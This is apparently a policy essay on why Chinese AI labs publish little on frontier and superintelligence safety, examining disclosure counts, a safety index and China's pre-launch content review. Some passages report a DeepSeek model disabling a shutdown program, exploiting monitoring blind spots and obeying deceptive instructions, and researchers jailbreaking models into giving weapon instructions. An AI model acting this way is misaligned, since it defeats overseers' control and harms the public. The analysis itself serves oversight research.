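# Why Chinese frontier AI labs say little publicly about superintelligence safety

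## The companies, the silence and the explanations offered

DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot AI and Zhipu build China's most capable AI models and compete in frontier AI, the development of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The leading American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) write publicly about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, and about how people might keep such systems under control. The four Chinese developers had published little on the subject up to the summer of 2026. That autumn, Tencent, a Chinese internet company outside the four, partly broke the silence by releasing a system card, a document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

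Governments now discuss superintelligence more openly than the companies do. In September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a regular dialogue on superintelligence and open a channel for reporting incidents. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, an essay for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, Lee (2026) writes of Chinese companies that "their safety work is real, but public discourse remains limited." Observers disagree about why the companies say so little publicly.

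### The four developers

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou startup controlled by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) recounts that its R1 model of January 2025 came close to American models at lower cost, and that the shock gave the chipmaker Nvidia the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026. Dina (2026) reported in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* that Liang put in a controlling share of that round, with Tencent and the battery maker CATL as the top backers.

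DeepSeek's second funding round, in October, raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion), according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. State capital supplied about 27% of the round, up from 2% of the first, according to a Chinese summary of that report, 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). At the 615.5 billion yuan valuation reported in 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*, the state's contribution would buy less than 5% of the company.

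DeepSeek previewed its V4 model in April 2026 and followed it in September with V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its parameters (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*). In late October, the next generation had appeared only as three names in the company's public code, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code repository* (2026). Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that Liang repeatedly told investors in May that he was committed to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

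Qwen is a team within Alibaba. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, described it in 2025 as the primary AI lab in the company's cloud division. It can use Alibaba's own data centres, and it releases models in many sizes, while the three startups each concentrate on one flagship. In September 2025 Qwen passed Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. In July 2026 Alibaba released a preview of Qwen3.8-Max, which it describes as Qwen's strongest model.

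Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI, the Beijing startup that makes the Kimi models, in 2023 after doing AI research at Carnegie Mellon University. The company's investors include Alibaba and Tencent, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026), so the four developers are not entirely separate. Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, reported plans for a Hong Kong listing in the first quarter of 2027. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026 and then posted the weights for anyone to use.

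Zhipu, known internationally as Z.ai, began as a spin-off of Tsinghua University in Beijing. It is publicly traded and had a market value of about $66 billion in September 2026. It launched GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August.

How close these companies are to the frontier depends on the month and the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. In July, Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, and McGuire called it probably the most capable Chinese model (Froman and McGuire, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*). By mid-September it had slipped to ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Estimates that autumn were still favorable to Chinese models. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox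 browser, put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record.

At the end of October Artificial Analysis changed its index, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more private tests. By early December no Chinese model remained in its top ten. The highest-ranked, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth with 47 points, against 65 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, points out that the Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old index. He still thinks the new one is fairer, because it measures whether a model can work alone for long stretches on hard problems.

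The newer index is probably the better guide for questions of safety. Frontier risk means severe harm that highly capable models could cause or enable, such as biological or cyber attacks, and such harm depends more on sustained technical work than on answering questions well. A July test by the American and British governments is consistent with this. Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world on another measure that month, scored 32.2% on cyberattack tasks, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

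### What the companies are not publishing

To judge whether a company is silent, we need some idea of what it would otherwise publish. The practice of American companies gives us four things to look for.

The first is a frontier safety framework, a published policy in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts capabilities in areas such as cyberattack into "High" and "Critical" levels and ties safeguards to each. The second is the results of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. The government cyber test of Kimi K3 was one of these evaluations, and the public figure for this Chinese model came from two foreign governments. A system card collects such results for a particular model, and Anthropic issues one with each new generation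 of Claude models.

The last item, a plan for controlling systems smarter than the people in charge of them, is the rarest. Google DeepMind's long 2025 paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, comes fairly close, but it mostly describes work still to be done and concentrates on systems about as able as the top 1% of skilled adults, well short of superintelligence. OpenAI set up a team in 2023 to solve the problem within four years and dissolved it less than a year later. Nobody in either country has published a finished plan. The documents that the four Chinese developers lack are partial and changeable, but they are still worth having because outsiders can check a company's conduct against them.

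"Silence" can also describe four quite different situations:

- A company does no work on frontier risk.
- It does the work and keeps the results private. DeepSeek reportedly belongs here: Lee cites a press report that it evaluates its models for frontier risks without publishing what it finds.
- It publishes, but only in Chinese. Chinese firms signed a domestic safety pledge in December 2024, and the text that Lee links to is a post on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, where few foreign readers would come across it.
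- It works on other risks, such as political content or data leaks, and calls that work safety.

An outsider can test the last two explanations by reading Chinese documents. It is much harder to tell whether a company does safety work privately or does none, because in both cases it publishes nothing. A leak or an anonymous source may suggest which is true, as with DeepSeek, but outsiders still cannot learn from it which tests the company ran, how hard it tried to make the model fail, or whether a bad result would have stopped a release.

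### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", an ambiguity that more searching can't resolve. English-speaking researchers usually use "safety" for concerns about what a system might do by accident or of its own accord, and "security" for protection against hostile people. A translator has to choose between the two words even if the Chinese author did not.

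In September 2026, Chen Yixin, China's Minister of State Security, published an essay whose title calls for fortifying the "AI security barrier". The Chinese word translated as "security", which also appears in the name of Chen's ministry, can equally mean "safety". But "AI safety barrier" would be a mistranslation, because it would lead American readers to expect an argument about dangerous models. As Lee describes the essay, Chen opened with political security, particularly hostile forces that use synthetic video and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion warfare".

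It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, reading every *anquan* as "security" and missing Chinese texts that do discuss loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Counting how often a company uses the word therefore reveals very little, and readers need to look at which harms the company names.

### The explanations and what each predicts

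Perhaps the state does the job that company policies do in America. Before launching a public generative AI service in China, a company must pass a filing, which is a registration and security assessment run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator of online content and generative AI services. A company that has satisfied the CAC might see little reason to write its own policy. If this explanation is right, the rules should cover frontier risk, and assessors should demand tests for biological and cyber misuse and for loss of control. The CAC's latest governance framework recognises loss of control, according to Lee, but recognising a risk without requiring developers to test for it would be weak support for this explanation.

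A second account also starts with the Chinese state, whose regulators care first about content security, which means keeping illegal or politically forbidden material out of what a service produces. Lee argues that a Chinese developer's most immediate constraint is usually the fear of a violation involving politically sensitive content, which could endanger the whole business, and that distant catastrophes are hard to prioritise under that pressure. On this view, companies should have plenty of safety staff and tests, nearly all of them aimed at forbidden output. The two accounts differ on what the rules require. If the filing includes serious tests for frontier risk, state rules may really be substituting for company policy, but if it consists mostly of content checks, the rules are directing companies to work on a different problem.

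Other observers attribute the silence to temperament. DeepSeek in particular says little to anyone, and it did not comment when the state-run *Global Times* asked about reports of its October funding round, according to the newspaper's *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). If a low profile is the cause, companies should be equally quiet on other subjects. This test needs some care, since a firm can refuse interviews and still publish its prices, model weights and technical methods in detail. A developer that publishes its engineering but does not discuss its risks has chosen to stay quiet about risks, and a general preference for a low profile does not explain that choice.

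The easiest explanation to check is that the companies discuss safety only in Chinese. If so, a search in Chinese should turn up frameworks, evaluations and plans comparable to the American ones. There is already reason to doubt this, because the companies want foreign users, and Interconnects observed in 2025 that the Qwen team had made a particular effort to support Western developers. Anyone who favours this explanation has to say why the companies would leave safety documents in particular untranslated.

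Another explanation may be that few people in China work on the subject. Lee describes a frontier-risk community that appears to have far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. If a shortage of researchers explains the companies' silence, publications should come mainly from the places where those researchers work, such as universities and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, and companies with close academic ties should say more than the rest. Zhipu, which has its origins at Tsinghua, is the natural company on which to test this.

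A final explanation is that Chinese labs are behind the frontier. A company whose models trail by several months can reason that another developer has already tested and released a system at least as dangerous without causing a catastrophe. Kimi K3's low cyber score makes this argument reasonable. The argument is weaker for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall the weights if users later find a way to make them dangerous. If distance from the frontier explains the silence, labs should disclose more as the gap closes, and the developer nearest the frontier, which was Moonshot for a few weeks in the summer of 2026, should publish first.

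Several of these explanations could be true at once. The filing system and the content rules apply to all four companies, so neither can explain why one company says more than another. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of international pledges made at Seoul in 2024, while DeepSeek has not published the evaluations it reportedly ran. The timing also counts against the distance explanation, which holds that Chinese developers will speak once they catch up, because the silence began to break in autumn 2026, the same season that Chinese models fell out of the top ten. This evidence is suggestive at best, since part of that fall came from the change of index.

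## What Chinese developers have and have not published

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked for published safety test results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found them for 31 models, or 3.6%. Only nine models, or 1.1%, had results available by the day of release, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The study, *Beijing will not pace the frontier*, appeared in October 2026 and covers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax and StepFun.

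The 3.6% depends heavily on what SemiAnalysis counted as a model and what it counted as a result.

### How SemiAnalysis counted

SemiAnalysis accepted a result only if it was specific, public and tied to a particular version of a model. It could concern harmful answers, ways around the model's restrictions, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, according to a summary on a Russian computer-security news site, SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026). The 857 releases divide like this:

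- 31 had a published result.
- 10 came with a claim about safety but no figures.
- 3 had safety results or testing mentioned only in press reports or accounts for investors.
- 813, or 94.9%, had nothing.

Besides the nine models with results by launch, SecurityLab reports 16 whose results came later, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Its summary does not give the timing for the other six. Six weeks is a long delay for an open-weight model because many users will have downloaded it by then.

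The 3.6% figure overstates reporting on frontier risk, because a company could be counted among the 31 for reporting how often its model refuses rude requests, which has little to do with biological weapons or loss of control. Only three documents reported tests of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological harm, and the one for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment.

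Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu published results for 11 of their 540 releases, about 2%, while the five start-ups published them for 20 of 317, about 6%. These shares are not a reliable ranking, because SemiAnalysis did not split every company's models into variants in the same way. Alibaba's total of 238 includes every size and every dated snapshot, so one generation of Qwen can add a dozen or more releases without published results, where a start-up with one flagship would add one. If we counted Alibaba's 238 releases as 50 models and none of its results were lost in the merging, the large companies' share would rise to about 3%.

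The headline figure has the same problem. If a developer releases eight sizes of a model and publishes tests of only the largest, its disclosure rate is 12.5% when counted by release and 100% when counted by flagship. If the 857 releases hypothetically included 100 flagships, the 31 results would give a flagship rate of at most 31%. Reaching that rate would require each result to belong to a different flagship, and some probably belong to smaller models or to several versions of the same one.

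Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before answering, and SecurityLab describes them as the fastest-developing kind. SemiAnalysis found no published results for 93% of them. Counting only these more advanced models therefore roughly doubles the disclosure rate, to 7%. Counting only flagship models might give a higher rate, but it would have to be much higher to change the overall finding that most models have no published results.

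SemiAnalysis's sample begins in 2021, before ChatGPT existed and when few developers anywhere released safety results with a language model, so old models lower the rate. The sample also contains only Chinese companies, so it doesn't show how American developers would score on the same measure. An American developer that publishes a long system card for its best model may release small variants with much less.

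### Tests that the count cannot see

Companies may have privately tested the models in the 813 releases for which they published nothing. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models this way, and China's mandatory review before launch produces assessments that the regulator sees but the public does not. The count therefore measures disclosure and is almost no guide to how much testing companies do.

Outsiders also publish results about Chinese models. In October 2026 a Chinese AI-safety group reported that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions. But according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model could still switch off a program meant to stop it, exploit blind spots in the monitoring of its work, and obey deceptive instructions during a long task. These tests provide some direct evidence about loss of control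 in a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek has not said whether it knew of these behaviours before release or what it would have done about them.

Developers can also have safety results published through the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. CAICT invited companies to register their models for safety assessments in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. A developer that takes part may feel that it has done its public duty without writing its own report. But a company that expects a poor result can presumably choose not to register.

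### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of counting documents. The institute is an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition covers nine developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu (listed as Z.ai). It does not cover Moonshot, which briefly had China's highest-ranked model that month.

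The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew. They graded against an absolute standard, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute converted the grades to points on the American scale, where an A is 4 and an F is 0, averaged them within each area, and then averaged the six area scores.

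| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Zhipu | D | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
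| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

All three Chinese companies also received an F for existential safety, as did Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral. This category covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, and no company scored above a D+. The experts saw little credible strategy, or little sign of engagement with the subject, at the three Chinese companies, xAI and Mistral, but gave Meta some credit for starting to engage with frontier risks.

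The Chinese companies score much better on "current harms", which relies partly on outside benchmarks of model behavior. Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud sit just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind in this area and well above Meta. Reviewers credited Alibaba with disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave more openly than its peers. The Chinese companies fall furthest behind on risk assessment, where the experts could give credit only for tests that a developer had described. A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing gets the same F as one that does not test, and the Future of Life Institute concedes that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor safety work.

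### Does the index favour American companies?

The institute's indicators favor American and European practices to some extent. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing and give credit for the kind of published policy familiar from American and European companies. Half of the ten information-sharing indicators concern voluntary cooperation, including adherence to a European Union code of practice and reports to a process run by the G7, which does not include China. One of the ten is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The safety frameworks section is based on the assumption that a responsible developer writes down its own thresholds and procedures, which Chinese companies have not done.

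The institute is aware of the problem, and gave the experts a guide to Chinese laws, standards and drafts in the areas they graded. It says Chinese companies may make few voluntary commitments partly because of what regulators there expect. One of the seven experts, Yi Zeng, is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The guide may even have helped the Chinese companies, because the institute says their ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment and owe little to the companies' own safety leadership. But for very advanced systems, the experts dismissed deferring to government guidance as "complete passivity".

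A rough calculation suggests that the indicators' American slant has little effect on the Chinese companies' scores. If we convert the published letter grades to points and leave out governance and information sharing, each Chinese company's average changes by less than a tenth of a point, and two of the three averages fall. The companies score badly mainly because of their failing grades for risk assessment and existential safety. The importance of a whistleblowing policy is open to dispute, but whether a model can help someone make a pathogen matters as much in China as in the United States.

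The institute says it used consistent search protocols for all companies but does not say which languages it searched in. It could therefore have missed a safety document published only in Chinese, particularly from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, neither of which returned the survey. Zhipu returned the survey and could have pointed out anything the staff had missed, but it still received an F for risk assessment.

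The small differences in the table mean very little. Zhipu leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.01 points, and a slightly lower grade from one expert could have reversed their order. The fall since December is also small in points for some companies, and the institute has since added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. I would put more weight on the evidence behind the grades than on the grades.

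### Meta, xAI and Mistral

The gap in overall scores seems to have more to do with tier than with nationality. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 2.32 points, the three Chinese companies average 0.74, and Meta, xAI and Mistral average 0.77. In December 2025 Meta and xAI received the same grade, D, as Zhipu and DeepSeek. Comparing Chinese labs with only Anthropic and OpenAI means comparing an ordinary group of companies with the best American ones.

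But the scores combine how a company behaves with what it publishes. xAI failed on current harms after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of real people, including minors. That failure is serious, but it has no bearing on whether xAI publishes safety tests. The American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have all published frontier safety frameworks. As of June 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Zhipu and Mistral had not.

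The documents released with each company's flagship model show the same division. Meta reported that its Muse Spark model, without safeguards, reached the company's own "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological harm, and that safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. xAI's document for Grok 4.1 is much less detailed. It compares the model's scores on biological, chemical and cyber tests with those of other models, but doesn't assign it a risk level. One expert complained of "gaping holes", though outsiders can at least read the document and dispute it. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of biological, chemical or cyber risk testing for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max.

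Zhipu's technical report for GLM-5 gives a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. Anthropic used the same test in its cyber risk assessment of Claude Opus 4.7. Zhipu presented the score as a measure of capability, and the institute decided that it was not a risk assessment. This seems right to me, because Zhipu did not say what score would have worried it. Still, Zhipu ran a test relevant to frontier risk and published the score, so secrecy about test results cannot fully explain why Chinese labs say little about superintelligence safety.

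Meta and xAI publish more than the Chinese companies despite having poor overall records, probably partly because of the law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model, and the Future of Life Institute notes that the five American companies published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of the American companies' apparent openness is therefore compliance. This fits the idea that developers mostly publish what their governments ask them to, and it makes distance from the frontier a weaker explanation, since neither Meta nor xAI makes the strongest models. Mistral fits less well, because it is based in the European Union, which has its own rules for general-purpose models, and it had published no framework either.

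## The mandatory review of AI services before launch

Before they launch a product, Chinese developers write a good deal about safety for a regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), in the assessment submitted with each filing. Whether this review replaces the safety policies that American companies publish depends on what its tests cover.

### From finished model to public chatbot

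The main binding rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. They cover the legality of training data, personal information, intellectual property, discrimination and the accuracy of answers, and they require services to "uphold core socialist values". Zou and Zhang, scholars of law and media, write that the Measures mainly address risks to "information content safety and security". Regulators dropped some of the most demanding provisions after hearing from the industry, according to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2024).

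In China, a company must file an AI service before launch if the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. A chatbot that will discuss the news with anyone plainly can. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 registry records up to November 2025, describes the duty as covering every public-facing model.

The startup then carries out a security assessment. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, traces this requirement to Article 17 of the Measures. The startup can do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. Either way, the assessor goes through a technical standard provision by provision, marks each one "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", and attaches evidence. If the startup does the assessment itself, its legal representative signs the report, along with the managers responsible for the safety assessment and the legal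 review.

The startup submits this report with its filing. According to Qian, the wait is usually two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three months for a service that runs on an existing one. At least on paper, an application is not automatically rejected if the company fails to meet a provision. The company can explain what it has tried and how it plans to comply, and the report then concludes that it has "partially met" the requirements. The standard does not specify what the CAC should do with such a report.

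After approval, the chatbot gets an entry in a public registry. Qian could work out from these entries who had built which models, where, and roughly when. The company and the regulator keep the scores and the signed report private.

### Thirty-one kinds of bad answer

The tests come from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which the CAC supervises. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024) lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each.

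| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk | Questions in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 | 140 |
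| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Badly wrong or useless medical answers | 20 | 40 |

These minimums total 1,130 questions, but the bank must hold at least 2,000, so the company decides how to spread the other 870. The company also needs a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which it should update weekly.

Similar limits apply to training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of it is illegal or "unhealthy" material. Staff then check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and 96% of them must be acceptable. Software also checks at least 10% of the training data, of which 98% must be acceptable.

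A national version followed in April 2025 and took effect that November. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, keeps the same 31 risks and the 2,000-question bank. The standard is officially "recommended", but its introduction says that it supports filing and evaluation, so a company that wants approval has good reason to treat it as compulsory.

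Alibaba Cloud helped draft both of these documents, Zhipu the 2024 text and DeepSeek the 2025 one. Those three companies should therefore know which risks the tests leave out. Moonshot is not listed as a drafter of either document.

### How many bad answers a model may give

To test the startup's chatbot under TC260-003, assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random from the question bank and read the chatbot's answers. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks, so a chatbot can give 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. Assessors also check the answers to samples of at least 1,000 questions with keywords and with a classification model (software trained to sort text into categories), and each check has the same 90% threshold.

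The 90% pass rate is an average over all the risks. Suppose the bank has 2,000 questions, 50 of them about the promotion of terrorism or extremism. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of these. A model could fail all 25, fail another 75 questions on other subjects, and still reach 90%. The CAC might well object to such a model even though it met the required pass rate.

Two other tests measure refusals. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from a bank that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They draw 300 more from a bank of questions that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 15. The second bank must include questions about China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether. It has to train the model to discuss these subjects acceptably, which is much harder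 than blocking them.

All this takes staff and time. Yu, who compared four Chinese chatbots for the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2024, reported that DeepSeek had twenty people writing test cases for various categories of safety. That is a substantial safety effort for a startup, but we don't know from this how many of the twenty, if any, worked on frontier risk.

### Deception, self-replication and weapons

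TC260-003 does mention dangers that worry people who write about superintelligence. Its general provisions say that companies "shall pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI. Companies are to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to focus on risks such as its use to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

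The word "shall" makes this a requirement, since TC260 uses "should" for recommendations. But the sentence is in Chapter 4, and the assessment covers only Chapters 5 to 8, so a company does not have to report how it paid attention or what it found. TC260 also gave no test questions, sample size or pass rate for these risks, although it specified all three for discrimination by age.

The 2025 national standard was developed from this document, but the sentence appears in neither its requirements nor its list of risks. As a result, the standard that companies use for filing became weaker on this point in a year when models were becoming much more capable. The drafters may have decided that a technical standard was the wrong place for a duty nobody could check. The CAC's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework covers loss of control separately.

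SemiAnalysis concluded in its October 2026 study that a Chinese lab can comply with every rule without running a dangerous-capability evaluation, and the two standards support that conclusion. Some dangerous answers would still count against a model. For example, an assessor could reasonably classify instructions for growing a pathogen as a danger to other people's health or as content that the law prohibits.

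The Chinese test records what a chatbot says in reply to a question, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation tries to establish what the model could do for a determined user, if necessary with its safeguards off, as Meta did with Muse Spark. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but reliably refuses would pass the Chinese test. Its refusals are adequate protection only while they hold, and users of an open-weight model can train them away. The test is even less suited to detecting loss of control, because an agent can disable its own monitoring halfway through a long task without giving a bad answer to any question.

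### What falls outside the review

The review applies only to services offered to the public in China. Qian lists internal corporate use, non-public research and overseas operations among the activities the registry does not capture. The exemption for internal use matters most for superintelligence, because a company could use a powerful model to speed up its own AI research for months, and the filing rules would not apply until it offered the model to the public.

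The review also has a gap for open-weight models. TC260 defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interface, such as a chat window or a connection for other programs. Uploading a file of parameters to a foreign website does not clearly count as offering such a service. If the developer also runs a chatbot in China on the same model, that chatbot needs approval, but people who download the weights can run them without its filters. Yu found in 2024 that versions of Alibaba's Qwen and the startup Baichuan's model on Hugging Face sometimes answered political questions more freely than the same companies' Chinese services did. Some of the content controls were therefore part of the service and missing from the downloadable model.

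A commentary accompanying the policy proposal *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* complained that DeepSeek had released the weights of its V3.2 model without any documented safety testing. In July 2026, when Kimi K3 appeared, ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* asked whether Beijing had any way to catch a Chinese model as dangerous as Anthropic's Mythos before its developer posted the weights. The filing system, as the standards describe it, does not provide one.

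The review also does not become stricter as models improve. Tongji University has registered CivilGPT, a model for civil engineers, which must meet the same 90% threshold under TC260-003 as a frontier model from DeepSeek. No level of skill at biology or hacking triggers extra tests. Most updates also don't appear in the public record. For example, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single registry entry. The national standard calls for a new in-house assessment after an important update. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter measures when companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

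Since 2025, Chinese regulators have added binding rules on labelling AI-generated material, on companion chatbots and on agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Such rules can have little to do with frontier risk. Labelling, for example, helps viewers recognise a synthetic video but doesn't show whether the model behind it could help with a cyberattack.

### Does the review replace company policies?

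In *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, an essay for The Conversation, Carr (2026) argues that American executives are calling for institutions that China already has. China regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022 and synthetic media from January 2023, and then added the Interim Measures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants independent evaluators inside AI companies, and Carr says that Chinese assessment and filing "perform some of the same functions".

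Carr is right that China has a regulator that can delay a launch, a standard with numerical requirements, and managers who must sign for the results. A Chinese executive could sincerely believe that the company had already accounted for its safety to the people entitled to ask, which would help explain the absence of published policies. But for frontier risks such as chemical weapons and loss of control, Carr's evidence is the CAC's governance framework, which is voluntary. The essay does not point to a binding test for any of these risks.

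The chatbots' behavior is also evidence against substitution. In late 2025 the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, used a simple jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model past its restrictions, to get DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to explain how to make drugs, explosives and a biological weapon. The jailbreak was about three years old, and OpenAI had long since blocked it. The researchers needed about five minutes, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute had reported that some models took up to seven hours to break. DeepSeek reported in its own technical papers that its model's jailbreak rate was up to three times that of comparable models.

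These tests were informal, and the China Media Project did not report how many attempts failed. R1 was already old by then, and a Chinese safety group found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model in October 2026. American models have weaknesses too. Still, the researchers tested R1 on DeepSeek's own website, where the company's additional risk controls were presumably running. Heavy regulation had not given R1 even ordinary resistance to a well-known trick. This is roughly what one would expect from a review that TC260 designed mainly around forbidden content and that allows one answer in ten to be bad.

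*Emergency Response Measures* argues that the Chinese government already has the tools to require frontier safety policies. The filing system makes this plausible, because officials could add dangerous-capability evaluations to an assessment that companies already have to complete. They have not done so, and the state currently does little of this work.

### Why a forbidden answer is the nearer threat

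The content-security explanation fits the standards much better. More than half of the 31 risks concern political and social values or discrimination, and these account for 850 of the 1,130 questions required at minimum. The officials who approve a chatbot also police its content. According to Lee, the CAC, a Communist Party organ, oversees content rules, algorithm filings, security assessments and the labelling of synthetic media.

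A company risks content violations from a chatbot's first day. If the chatbot gives ten million answers a day and one in a million breaks a political rule, there are ten violations daily, any of which a user can photograph and post. Chen Yixin, the security minister, warned in September 2026 that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could spread quickly and set off unrest, so officials are unlikely to regard such an incident as a technical error. The company depends on those officials for its next approval, and its managers signed the last assessment.

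A dangerous capability is a much more distant problem for the same managers. It may appear first in a later model or a foreign competitor's, and no Chinese standard sets a level at which they would have to stop. Companies also have a financial reason to put filing first. Qian reports that dozens of Chinese cities pay companies for each filing, and that Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million yuan to 5 million (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025. A company can collect such a reward without testing for biological or cyber misuse.

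This explains where Chinese companies put their safety staff better than it explains why they say so little publicly. American developers also have to keep their chatbots from producing offensive or illegal material, and the largest of them still publish frontier evaluations. Alibaba has the money to do both. DeepSeek reportedly does test for frontier risks, so content work has not used up all its capacity, and TC260's standard doesn't prevent it from publishing the results. It may prefer not to publish them because a report that a new model could help someone build a weapon would give the CAC a reason to delay a launch that the ordinary tests would have allowed.

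## Government documents on losing control of AI

The tests that a Chinese chatbot must pass barely cover frontier risk, but Chinese officials have written about loss of control since 2024. Their main text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 drafts under the CAC's guidance and has published in a new version each September. A Chinese developer could point to it and answer that the state has already addressed the issue. Whether that is a good answer depends on what the framework contains and whether anyone has to follow it.

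### From a distant scenario to reported behaviour

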